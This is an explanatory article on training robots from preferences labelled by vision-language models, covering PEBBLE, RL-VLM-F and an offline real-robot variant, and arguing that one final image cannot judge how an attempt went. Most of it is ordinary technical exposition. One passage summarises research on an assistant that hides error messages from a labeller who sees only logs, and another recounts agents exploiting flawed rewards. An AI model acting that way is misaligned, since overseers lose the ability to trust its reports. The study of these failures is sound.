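# Vision-language models as preference labellers, and what a single final image fails to show them

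## Learning from comparisons, and why models replaced human labellers

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other agent that learns by trial and error, without a written formula for good behaviour. A labeller looks at two attempts at a task and says which is better. A neural network learns from many of these comparisons to score each moment of an attempt, and the robot then practises until its behaviour earns high scores. At first the labeller was a person, or a script standing in for one. Since 2024 researchers have also used vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. These models are often given only one image of each attempt, which is enough for some tasks but in others may leave out what made one attempt better.

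For a robot arm that has to open a drawer, the *state* describes the scene at one time step, including where the gripper is, how wide its fingers are open, and where the drawer handle is. The *policy* is the rule the arm uses to choose an action in each state. An action here is a small movement of the gripper and a force on its fingers. Each action leads to a new state, and the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The *reward* is a number for each step. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning changes the policy to maximize the total reward along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

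Someone has to supply the reward. An untrained arm moving at random will hardly ever open a drawer, so if the reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, it is nearly always 0 and the arm learns nothing from it. It helps to give some points for approaching the handle, more for gripping it, and more for each centimetre of pull, but on a real robot each of those needs a measurement. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers that detect a door opening and thermal cameras that follow pouring. Hand-written rewards also have loopholes. In the same paper, a simulated two-legged walker trained on its benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human labeller, it used both legs.

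### From comparisons to a reward

It is unclear how to write a reward formula for a task like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used these examples to argue for learning the reward from people instead. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called a tie, or said they could not compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 answers brought the agent close to its performance with the true reward. With 900 answers, in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula.

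A clip of this kind is a *segment*, a stretch of a trajectory, and it can be as short as a single state. The labeller's verdict on a pair is a *preference label*: 0 if the first segment is better, 1 if the second is, and -1 if the labeller cannot tell. A label of -1 is an *abstention*, and training usually discards the pair. (Christiano and colleagues kept ties as half a vote for each side. Work with VLMs tends to fold them into -1.)

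The network that learns from these labels is the *reward model*. It gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the numbers for all steps in a segment add up to a total. Call the totals $R_0$ for the first segment, $\sigma^0$, and $R_1$ for the second, $\sigma^1$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the totals into the probability that a labeller prefers the second segment:

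$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_0)}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals, so only that difference matters. If the second segment totals 2 and the first totals 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same answer. Equal totals give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

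Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the verdicts the labeller actually returned. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair with label $y$ is

$$L = -\big[(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\big]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 for a label of 1 and 1.31 for a label of 0. The slope of the loss with respect to $R_1-R_0$ is $P-y$, where $P$ is the probability for the second segment. The slope is -0.27 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.73 for the label that contradicts it, so the contradicting label shifts the model nearly three times as hard. This helps the model correct its mistakes, but it also means that a wrong label does disproportionate harm when the model already had the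 pair right. To allow for labelling errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a human labeller answers at random 10% of the time.

A label covers a whole segment and doesn't show which steps were responsible for it. The reward model has to learn this from many labels, as similar states turn up in better and worse segments. Comparing single states avoids this problem, but it worked worse in tests. In simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons of single frames. Lee and colleagues got better learning from longer segments than from single steps on a four-legged walking task. Both tests used a script that read the true reward, so every label was correct, and single frames did worse because each label gave the reward model less information. A labeller that misjudges the frame adds a further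 problem.

### The training loop

PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, matters here because later VLM work took over its machinery. It begins with a phase that has nothing to do with the task. An untrained arm only twitches, and a labeller who compares two clips of twitching has little to go on. So the arm first earns a temporary reward for reaching states that lie far from the ones it has already visited. After that a cycle begins:

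1. The arm acts under its current policy, and the program stores every step in a memory, together with the reward that the current reward model gives it.
2. At intervals the program picks pairs of segments from the memory and asks the labeller for verdicts. It favours pairs on which the reward model is close to undecided.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
4. It then goes back through the entire memory and replaces each stored reward with the new model's number.
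5. The policy trains on the relabelled memory, and the arm returns to acting.

The fourth step, relabelling, gave the method part of its name. Older preference-based methods wasted experience by discarding it once the policy had changed. PEBBLE reuses it, but experience from early in training was scored by an early and probably bad reward model. Without relabelling, the policy would learn from a mixture of contradictory rewards. Relabelling alone made a large difference on the four-legged walking task.

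For drawer opening, PEBBLE used segments of 10 time steps and collected 128 labels every 4,800 steps. With a scripted labeller, it matched an agent trained directly on the true reward, both on this task and five other manipulation tasks.

### Ground truth in simulation

Those six tasks come from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a simulator built for research on learning many tasks at once. It contains 50 table-top tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a block into a hole. Each task has a hand-written reward from 0 to 10 at every step, with 10 for a solved task. A separate test for success typically checks whether the object is within a few centimetres of its goal.

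Researchers can use the built-in reward to check a labeller. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, sets out the usual rule, which is to add up that reward over each segment and prefer the segment with the larger sum. This preference is the *ground-truth label*. *Label accuracy* is the share of a labeller's verdicts that agree with the ground-truth label, and it depends on how abstentions are counted. Suppose a VLM sees 100 pairs, abstains on 20 and gets 64 right. Its accuracy is 64% if abstentions count as failures and 80% if they are excluded.

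The term "ground truth" overstates what this reward measures. The reward for closing a door, for instance, gives up to 6 points for how near the door is to its target position and up to 3 for how near the gripper is to that same position, then jumps to 10 once the door is within the threshold. Speed matters only because an arm that finishes early receives the 10 points for more steps. The formula doesn't penalize jerky movement or collisions along the way. A label computed from it is correct about progress, but a person who cares how the arm got there might disagree with it.

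The reward formulas have also changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a new set of rewards had overwritten the original one without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached around 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. The two sets also differ in design, so they could give some pairs opposite ground-truth labels. A difference in scale alone would not change any labels, since they depend only on which sum of rewards is larger. Switching rewards has a large effect on learning. One multi-task algorithm reached a success rate of 26% on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 74% with the new. Results from different Meta-World papers are safe to compare only if both used the same version of the rewards.

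### What a human label costs

Each human label costs little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. PEBBLE's budget was 25,000 labels for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping a block into a hole. At the same pace and wage, 50,000 labels would take 50 hours and cost about $360, still a small sum for teaching a robot a task.

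Each new task needs a person available to label throughout training, because the agent keeps reaching states that no earlier label covered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. Researchers also repeat each experiment to average out luck. Ten runs, the number Lee and colleagues used in *PEBBLE*, would turn 50,000 labels into 500,000 and 50 hours of labelling into 500. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues call human input "prohibitive" for quick evaluation, and their benchmark uses scripted labellers throughout.

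A script labels comparisons instantly and for free, but it needs the true reward, and a task that already has a trustworthy reward formula doesn't need preferences. A VLM needs only a description of the goal and some pictures. Its labels can be useful without being perfect, as human labels were, since a camera angle can fool a person. In the 2017 robotics experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, and on one task they did better.

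### Asking for a score or for a comparison

The first VLM rewards skipped preferences altogether and asked for a score. They relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, so that a picture and its matching caption end up pointing in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the reward for a state to be the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, one for the current camera image and one for a sentence that describes the goal:

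$$R(s) = \frac{\text{text}(l)\cdot \text{image}(s)}{\lVert \text{text}(l)\rVert\,\lVert \text{image}(s)\rVert}$$

Here $l$ is the sentence and $s$ the state. For the drawer, $l$ might be "a robot arm next to an open drawer", and each frame's reward would depend on how well the frame matches that sentence. The method needs no labels and no separate reward model. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) also used CLIP unmodified, to train a single agent on thousands of goals written in ordinary language. Earlier work in Minecraft had first tuned CLIP on videos of the game.

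Rocamonde and colleagues tested eight poses on a simulated humanoid, using plain prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the authors watched 100 trajectories per task and counted a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Five poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, had a 100% success rate. Hands on hips reached 64%, while arms crossed and standing on one leg stayed at 0%. Standing on one leg may have failed because the simulated robot has round feet. The researchers suspected that arms crossed failed because CLIP could not distinguish a subtle change of posture from ordinary standing.

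The method was also sensitive to how the scene was rendered and which model was used. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time in the simulator's original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures and 100% with a better camera position as well. The robot learned to kneel with only the largest of four CLIP models. These results reflect the models of 2023, but it still matters that every task was a pose, which a single frame can show. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested using video encoders to go beyond such goals.

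A VLM that answers in text can rate an image from 0 to 1, or it can look at two images and say which is closer to the goal. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons, with one image per segment, and replaces PEBBLE's labeller with a VLM. Scores have to mean the same thing in every query. If the goal is to open a drawer, and a half-open drawer gets 0.6 in one query while a slightly wider one gets 0.55 in the next, the reward favours the drawer that is less open. In a comparison, both images are in the same query and the VLM only has to rank them. Christiano and colleagues had found that people were much more consistent at comparing than at scoring. They also found that on robotics tasks a reward model learned much better from comparisons than from scores, even when the scores were exact, probably because the size of the true reward varied so much. On Atari games, neither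 had a consistent advantage. All of this evidence comes from people and scripted labellers, so it supports using comparisons with VLMs only by analogy.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. A label is the same whether the second drawer is open one centimetre wider or twenty, so the reward model can recover such differences only from many labels, and abstentions reduce the number available. However, training a reward model on comparisons gives some protection from stray errors. If a VLM scores states directly, any misjudgement becomes part of the reward that the policy maximises. A reward model fitted to thousands of comparison labels dilutes an occasional mistake, though it still reproduces one that the VLM makes every time.

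## How a vision-language model labels pairs of images

RL-VLM-F keeps most of PEBBLE's training loop, but its labeller is a VLM that compares two still images instead of two clips. For each new task, the user writes a phrase that describes the goal, such as "to open the drawer". Wang and colleagues change only this phrase in the prompts from task to task.

The loop runs as follows:

1. The robot acts under its current policy. The program stores every step, as PEBBLE does, and also saves a camera image of each new state.
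2. At fixed intervals the program pauses for a labelling session. It picks two saved images at random, and repeats this until it has between 40 and 100 pairs, depending on the task.
3. For each pair, the VLM first describes and compares the two images in writing. A second query turns that text into a label of 0, 1 or -1.
4. The program drops the pairs labelled -1 and refits the reward model to all the other labels, old and new.
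5. The refitted model rescores everything in memory, and the policy goes on training with the new rewards.

Unlike PEBBLE, RL-VLM-F picks pairs blindly, and Wang and colleagues leave a smarter choice to future work.

Only the VLM and the reward model use the images. The policy receives exact numbers from the simulator. In Meta-World there are 39, including the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. So the method can produce a reward without access to the simulator's internal state, but in these experiments the policy still needed that access to choose actions.

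Because each segment is a single image, the Bradley-Terry formula compares two scores instead of two totals. Training the reward model therefore doesn't require working out which step led to the label, but the model also learns less from each comparison than it would from a comparison of clips, as in the earlier tests with scripted labellers.

### The two prompts

The first prompt contains both images and three questions: what does the first image show, what does the second image show, and do they differ in how well they achieve the goal? The VLM answers in its own words. The second prompt contains the same questions and the VLM's answer, but no images. The VLM must then say which image achieves the goal better, replying with 0 for the first, 1 for the second, or -1 if its earlier answer was uncertain or described no difference.

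A language model without vision could handle the second step, and Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for both steps only for simplicity. The label therefore depends entirely on the written description. If the first answer says that both drawers are open but not that one is open wider, the second step has no basis for a choice. The label -1 covers both real ties and descriptions too vague to support a choice. The program discards both, although real ties could have been used to train the reward model to give the two states equal scores.

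To test whether the written analysis helps, Wang and colleagues also tried a single prompt with nearly the same wording, including the three questions, that asked for the label straight away. They compared the two versions on opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole and straightening a rope. The robot did worse with the single prompt on three of the four tasks. The comparison measures how well the robot learned, not how often the VLM was right, so it is indirect evidence about the labels. Still, the main difference between the versions was whether the VLM wrote out its observations before choosing, so the robot probably did better with the written analysis because the labels were better.

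The goal phrase is the only place where the user can say what counts as good. For sweeping, it is "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". The phrase for moving a glass of water adds that not too many droplets should spill. None of the phrases mentions speed, smoothness or the robot's route.

### Which images the VLM compares

The program draws both images from everything the camera has recorded since training began. One might come from the middle of an early attempt and the other from the end of a recent one, or both might come from the same attempt. A final frame is no more likely to be drawn than any other frame. In preference learning terms, each segment has length 1 and can be any state.

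Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe the method differently in *VARP*, writing that methods such as RL-VLM-F often let a single final-state image represent an entire trajectory. Comparing final frames would also use one image per side, but each label would then apply to a whole attempt. If one attempt ended with the drawer open and another with it half open, the reward model would be trained to raise the total for the first attempt, including any steps the arm spent wandering about. In the original method, a label on the same two images means only that an open drawer is better than a half-open one. Wang and colleagues therefore measured label accuracy for judging states, which doesn't automatically carry over to judging attempts by their last frame.

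Cloth folding may have been an exception in the original experiments, with the model comparing only final states, but the little evidence available suggests otherwise. A simulated picker starts out holding the top left corner of the cloth, and each action only chooses where to put that corner down. The program saves the image that follows each action, so if an attempt ended after one placement, every saved image would show a final state. Wang and colleagues don't state how many placements an attempt allows. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses the same kind of action for its own cloth task and cuts attempts into segments of three frames, which suggests that its attempts last for more than one placement.

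### Seven tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. Three come from Meta-World and three from SoftGym, a simulator for cloth, rope and liquids. The last is CartPole, a standard introductory control problem.

| Task | Goal | Pairs per session | Steps between sessions | Maximum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
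| Open Drawer | Pull a drawer open | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth along its diagonal | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Straighten Rope | Straighten a tangled rope | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | Move a glass to a mark without spilling | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |

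The last column gives a maximum, and a run can stop well short of it. At 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, a Meta-World task would take 2 million steps to use up 20,000 pairs. Ni and colleagues later reran the original code in Meta-World for 500,000 steps and counted 5,000 labels. Each pair takes two calls to the VLM, one for each prompt. The budget for cloth is small because Wang and colleagues used a different VLM for that task, and its provider limited how many queries they could send.

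Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini-Pro as the VLM for the six tasks other than cloth. It did poorly on cloth, perhaps because a crumpled cloth is harder to interpret than a drawer, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task. Both models date from 2023 and are several generations old, so their results show what was possible when the method was new and shouldn't be read as the limit for current models.

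Four of the rival methods also needed only a text description and images:

- *VLM Score* asked the same VLM to rate single images from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict the ratings. It had the same number of queries as RL-VLM-F.
- *CLIP Score* used the match between image and caption as the reward, as Rocamonde and colleagues had done.
- *BLIP-2 Score* did the same with a newer image-and-text model.
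- *RoboCLIP* scored a video of the whole attempt against a sentence. Its underlying model had learned from clips of human activities, and Wang and colleagues ran it only on the three Meta-World tasks.

RL-VLM-F did better than all of them on every task. The CLIP and BLIP-2 scores solved only CartPole, and RoboCLIP did poorly on all three of its tasks. RoboCLIP works better with a demonstration video than with the sentence it was given here, but a video would have given it information that the other methods lacked.

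The comparison with VLM Score is the most useful, because the same model looked at the same kind of images and only the question changed. On the drawer task, the reward from VLM Score stayed at zero throughout. Wang and colleagues think the VLM rated most images 0, so the reward model could keep its error low by predicting 0 everywhere. Comparing two images avoids this problem, because two drawers that are both far from fully open might both score 0 even when one is open wider than the other. The earlier case for comparisons over scores was based on people and scripts, and this result extends it to a VLM.

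Wang and colleagues also ran the same training loop with perfect labels, using the simulator's built-in reward to label each comparison. RL-VLM-F matched or beat this version on all of the seven tasks except cloth folding. The results are averages over five runs per task, measured by success rate for the Meta-World tasks and by total built-in reward over an attempt for the others.

When a robot trained on the VLM's labels performs as well as one trained on perfect labels, the VLM's mistakes have done no visible harm to learning. Both robots could still perform poorly for other reasons, such as a reward model that learns little from single frames. In a separate comparison, though, the robot trained on the VLM's labels also matched the final performance of one trained directly on the built-in reward on most tasks.

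On Sweep Into, the VLM's labels led to better results than the "perfect" labels computed from the task's built-in reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, because it gives points for grasping the cube even though the robot only has to push it into the hole. The VLM's goal phrase mentioned only the distance between cube and hole. If Wang and colleagues are right, the "perfect" labels accurately reflected the built-in reward, but that reward was a flawed measure of the task.

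### How accurate the labels were

Wang and colleagues checked the labels directly against ground-truth labels from the built-in reward. They sorted the image pairs into ten bins by how much the two images differed in progress on the task. Progress is how far the drawer has come out in the drawer task, and how close the ball or cube is to its target in Soccer and Sweep Into. Within each bin they counted correct labels, wrong labels and abstentions separately, so an abstention lowers the share of correct labels without counting as an error.

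As the difference in progress between the two images grew, the VLM gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer abstentions. The researchers had expected this trend, since people also find it hard to rank two nearly identical images. It was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall.

The number of pairs in each bin during training depends on how the robot behaves. Early on, the drawer hardly moves, so most random pairs will show two closed or almost closed drawers, which are the pairs the VLM labels worst. Once the robot sometimes succeeds, some random pairs will show an obvious difference, so the labels probably improve as training goes on, even though the VLM stays the same.

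Some of the apparent errors may also come from how the labels were checked. The ground-truth labels come from the built-in reward, which includes more than progress. In Sweep Into, it includes the grasp. Wang and colleagues had made the robot invisible in the images. If the cube lies in the same spot in both, the ground-truth label may favour the image in which the gripper is holding it, but the images don't show which one that is, so the VLM can only abstain or guess. It is unclear how many pairs this affected, but it would make the VLM look worse than it was at judging what the images showed.

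Wang and colleagues tested the reward model trained on these labels on recordings of an expert solving each Meta-World task. An ideal reward would rise from the start of each recording to the end. The learned reward followed progress better than VLM Score did, but it was noisy and had many local minima, where the next correct move first lowered the reward. It was highest where the task was furthest along for the drawer and the ball, but not for Sweep Into. In their rerun, Ni and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between reward and progress across ten tasks, where 1 would mean that the reward always rises with progress.

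One likely reason the robot still learned from such a reward, and did so well on Sweep Into, is that the policy maximizes the total reward over many steps. A brief dip matters little if higher rewards follow, and the robot can learn to accept the dip after passing through it a few times by chance. A reward that peaks slightly before the goal can also be good enough if the robot tends to push the cube into the hole on its way to the peak. These explanations are guesses. The test also covers only the sensible states in an expert's recording, and the learned reward could be much further off in the many other states a robot visits during training.

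### What made the images easy to judge

Wang and colleagues changed the Meta-World tasks in three ways before showing them to the VLM. They made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't distract from the object, moved the camera so that the object was clearly visible near the centre of the image, and started the gripper close to the object. Ni and colleagues made the same kinds of changes in their rerun, so the rerun doesn't test how well the method works without them.

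The first and third changes depend on each other. A hand-written reward for the drawer usually gives some points as the gripper approaches the handle. With an invisible robot, every image of a closed drawer looks the same, whether the gripper is touching the handle or half a metre away, so the VLM can't reward the approach. Starting the gripper near the handle makes the approach short enough for the robot to complete by chance. Wang and colleagues give no reason for changing the starting position, but without that change a transparent robot would probably have had a much harder time finding the handle.

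The SoftGym tasks were simplified in a similar way, and none required the robot to learn how to grasp. The picker already held the corner of the cloth, two pickers already held the ends of the rope, and the glass could move only along one line.

The comparison between methods is still mostly fair, since only RoboCLIP saw the original robot, as in its own earlier setup. But the results give little evidence about ordinary camera footage, where an arm often blocks the view. For real robots, Wang and colleagues suggest inpainting, which removes the arm from a photograph and fills the gap with a guess at the background, but they did not test it.

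They also state three assumptions about when the method should work. The VLM must have learned from varied enough text and images to cope with new scenes. It must be able to compare several images at once. And the task must be one where the quality of a state can be "discerned from a single image or a sequence of images". The third assumption and the mathematics both allow for sequences, but all the experiments used single images. The seven tasks therefore give no evidence about how well a VLM would label longer segments.

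### From a fixed dataset to a real robot

RL-VLM-F needs a robot that can practise for hundreds of thousands of steps, which is slow on real hardware and risky around people. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to offline reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. The program goes through the steps once instead of repeating them in a loop. It draws random image pairs from the recordings, the VLM labels them with the same two prompts, and the reward model trains on all the labels and then gives every recorded step a reward. Implicit Q-Learning, a standard offline algorithm, then uses the recordings and their rewards to train the robot.

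That algorithm imitates the recorded actions, but not all of them equally. It learns two estimates from the rewards: $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$, an optimistic estimate of what the state is worth in general. The policy then copies each recorded action with the weight

$$e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. An action that led to more reward than expected gets a large weight, and a bad one gets a weight near zero. If $\beta$ were 0, every action would have a weight of 1 and the method would be plain imitation, mistakes included. The VLM's labels matter because they determine which actions count as mistakes.

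Venkataraman and colleagues first tried this in simulation on CartPole, Open Drawer, Soccer and Straighten Rope, reusing the labels that Gemini-Pro had given for the original experiments. The value of the labels was clearest when the recordings came from a robot moving at random. On Open Drawer, a policy trained on such recordings succeeded 91% of the time with the learned reward, 99% with the built-in reward and 19% with a constant reward for every step. Plain imitation succeeded 4% of the time. The learned-reward and constant-reward policies were otherwise trained the same way, so the improvement from 19% to 91% comes from the VLM's labels.

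The gain was smaller on other tasks. In Soccer, training on random recordings led to 23% success with the learned reward, 15% with a CLIP reward and 30% with the built-in reward, but results varied enough between runs to make the lead over CLIP uncertain. With expert recordings, nearly every method worked on the drawer task, including the constant reward, because there were hardly any mistakes to avoid. On rope recordings of medium quality, the imitation method Diffusion Policy clearly outperformed the learned reward, scoring 20.3 against 14.6.

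In the real-robot dressing test, a Sawyer arm already holding a garment had to pull one sleeve up to the shoulder of a wearer who kept still. The data came from an earlier study in which a robot had dressed real people, not always successfully, and contained 485 trajectories with 26,158 steps. GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, labelled 4,000 random pairs of images. The reward model and the policy used point clouds, sets of 3D points from a depth camera that trace the garment and the arm, because a short list of coordinates can't describe a moving garment.

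Here too, the labels concerned single moments, seldom the end of an attempt. The trajectories average 54 steps, so purely random sampling would match two final frames in only one or two out of 4,000 pairs.

For safety and consistency, Venkataraman and colleagues tested the policy on a manikin and a second robot arm instead of people. They ran five trials with each of three garments on each arm, and measured the share of the arm's length that the sleeve covered at the end. On the manikin, the sleeve covered about 0.9 of the arm with both the new method and DP3, which imitates all the recordings equally. On the robot arm, whose shape and pose differed more from those in the recordings, the sleeve covered 0.83 with the new method and 0.32 with DP3. DP3 kept pushing straight ahead instead of following the forearm, and the garment often got stuck.

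This shows that labels from a VLM can produce a working reward from real camera images without a simulator. It is weaker evidence for how much the labels contributed. In simulation, the constant reward separated the effect of the labels from that of the learning algorithm. The dressing test had no such control, and DP3 differs from the new method in both its labels and its learning algorithm, so part of the advantage on the robot arm could come from Implicit Q-Learning or the design of the policy.

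The labels also had visible faults. From some camera angles, GPT-4o missed that the robot was holding the garment and judged that the person was already dressed. Once it described a hanger that wasn't there. Early in an attempt, the sleeve had moved too little for the VLM to judge progress, and neighbouring frames produced unreliable labels, much as near-ties had in the original experiments. To avoid comparing neighbouring frames, Venkataraman and colleagues compared only images that were at least a minimum number of steps apart. This makes the two images easier to tell apart, but they can still look the same if nothing happened in between, for example because the sleeve was stuck.

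## What a single image can and cannot settle

So far, nearly every label has compared two moments. Comparing two whole attempts is a different task, even if the labeller still sees one image of each. Whether one image is enough then depends on what makes an attempt good.

### Three kinds of label

Suppose a robot arm has tried twice to open a drawer. A labeller could choose which of two moments looks better, which attempt ended better, or which attempt went better from start to finish.

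| Kind of label | What the labeller sees | What the label applies to | What makes one side better |
|---|---|---|---|
| State label | One image from each of two moments | Those two moments | The scene at that moment |
| Outcome label | The last frame of each attempt | Both whole attempts | The end state |
| Path label | The motion in each attempt, or a record of it | Both whole attempts | How the robot reached the end state |

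The *final-state image* is the last frame of an attempt. A *path-dependent criterion* is a standard, such as safety, smoothness or directness, that depends on how the robot reached the end state.

RL-VLM-F collects state labels. Final-state images suit outcome labels, so treating a labeller's answer about two such images as a path label causes problems. Singh and colleagues describe two attempts that end in the same configuration, one by a direct route and the other by a convoluted one. The attempts tie if only the outcome counts, but if the path counts, one is better and the images don't show which.

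Safety can be judged at a single moment or over a whole attempt. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests VLMs separately on single frames, pairs of frames and windows of ten frames. A single frame counts as a failure if the arm, or something it holds or pushes, is touching an obstacle it should avoid, or if such an obstacle is toppled at that time step. When neither frame in a pair shows a failure, the safer frame is the one with more space between gripper and obstacle. One image can be enough for these judgements because they concern only the moment it shows. But the last frame of an attempt may not show whether the arm touched the obstacle earlier.

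### Why a more capable labeller doesn't help

The argument against using final-state images for path labels has three steps:

1. A labeller that sees only two final-state images can base its verdict only on those images and the goal phrase, which is the same for every pair.
2. Some pairs of attempts produce the same two images but differ in which attempt is better.
3. The labeller therefore gives the same verdict on all of those pairs, or the same odds if it answers partly at random, so it can't always be right.

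The third step follows from the other two whether the labeller is a person, a VLM from 2023 or a far stronger model. The second step is a claim about the task, and it's false when only the end state matters.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling on label accuracy. Let $p$ be the chance that the first attempt is better, given the two images. A labeller that picks the first attempt with probability $q$ is right with probability

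$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the best choice is at one end: always pick the first attempt if $p$ is above 0.5, and always pick the second if it is below. The labeller is then right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. If it never abstains and there are no true ties, its accuracy over all pairs can't exceed the average

$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p, 1-p)\big]$$

If two final images are indistinguishable and the program shuffles their order, $p$ is exactly 0.5 and the labeller can only guess. When the images differ, they may give a hint about the path. If, for example, one image shows a cup out of place, and in 70% of such pairs the attempt with the displaced cup was also the rougher one, the ceiling for those pairs is 70%. A labeller can reach that ceiling by always choosing the tidier image, but it will be wrong about every pair in which the rougher attempt ended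 tidily.

A limit on single labels doesn't prove that the right reward is out of reach, because a reward model combines thousands of them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what unlimited comparisons could reveal if the labeller saw only part of what happened. In their model, the labeller has beliefs about which trajectories could have produced an observation and compares the average totals it would expect from them. Even a learner that knows these beliefs exactly can't always recover the true totals. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour, the comparisons leave open any change in the set

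$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

Here $\Gamma$ converts a reward for each state into a total for each trajectory, so $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains every pattern of totals that some reward could produce. $\mathbf{B}$ converts those totals into the labeller's expected total for each observation, and $\ker\mathbf{B}$ contains the patterns that $\mathbf{B}$ maps to zero. A nonzero change in both sets alters the totals of some trajectories but doesn't affect any comparison.

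Suppose there are only two routes to an open drawer, one direct and one a detour, and a labeller who sees the drawer open considers both equally likely. If we add 5 points to states that only the direct route visits and subtract 5 from states that only the detour visits, the labeller's expected total for an open drawer stays the same. It also stays the same if we give the extra points to the detour instead. The labels therefore fit a reward that favours the detour just as well as one that favours the direct route.

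This ambiguity doesn't always arise. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while the labeller reads only a log. In one version, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the comparisons can't distinguish the total rewards for the two cases. In another, the comparisons would miss only one kind of change, and no reward on states could produce it, so they do determine the total rewards. But that result requires the learner to know what the labeller believes about the unseen part. Standard preference training instead treats the labeller as if it had seen everything.

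### An invented example: 74%, 80% or 90%

In a hypothetical example, a VLM compares 100 pairs of attempts by their last frames. In 60 pairs, the frames show which attempt is better, and the VLM labels 90% of those correctly. In the other 40, which attempt is better depends only on the path, and the VLM is right half the time. It therefore labels 54 of the first group and 20 of the second correctly, for an overall accuracy of 74%.

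If all the errors in the first group come from misread images, a VLM that read every image correctly would get all 60 right, but still only 20 of the rest. The maximum accuracy is therefore 80%, and switching to a better VLM could add at most six percentage points.

If the VLM abstains on the 40 pairs it can't judge, its accuracy rises to 90% on the pairs it answers, or drops to 54% when abstentions count as failures. It reads images no better than before, and its labels still give the reward model no information about paths. Abstaining is the right choice for training, since 20 correct and 20 wrong guesses would only have added noise. But the 90% applies only to pairs that the last frames could settle. A method that showed the VLM the path and got 85 of all 100 pairs right would look less accurate, although it would supply 31 more correct labels.

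The 40% in this example would also change during training. Suppose that all successes look alike in the last frame, and so do all failures. If the robot succeeds with probability $s$, two attempts end alike with probability $s^2+(1-s)^2$. This is 0.5 if the robot succeeds half the time and 0.82 if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. Final-state images are therefore least informative at the beginning and end of training. Real failures vary more, since one drawer may be half open and another closed, so the problem is probably worse towards the end. By then the robot opens the drawer nearly every time, and most of what is left to improve is how it does so.

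*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a training method that compares eight attempts at the same scene. The method scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, and learns nothing from a group in which all eight scores are the same. When two simulated arms had to lift a pot, it discarded 70% of its earliest batches and about 20% of later ones.

### What the last frame shows about the path

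How much a final-state image reveals depends on whether the motion left a visible trace.

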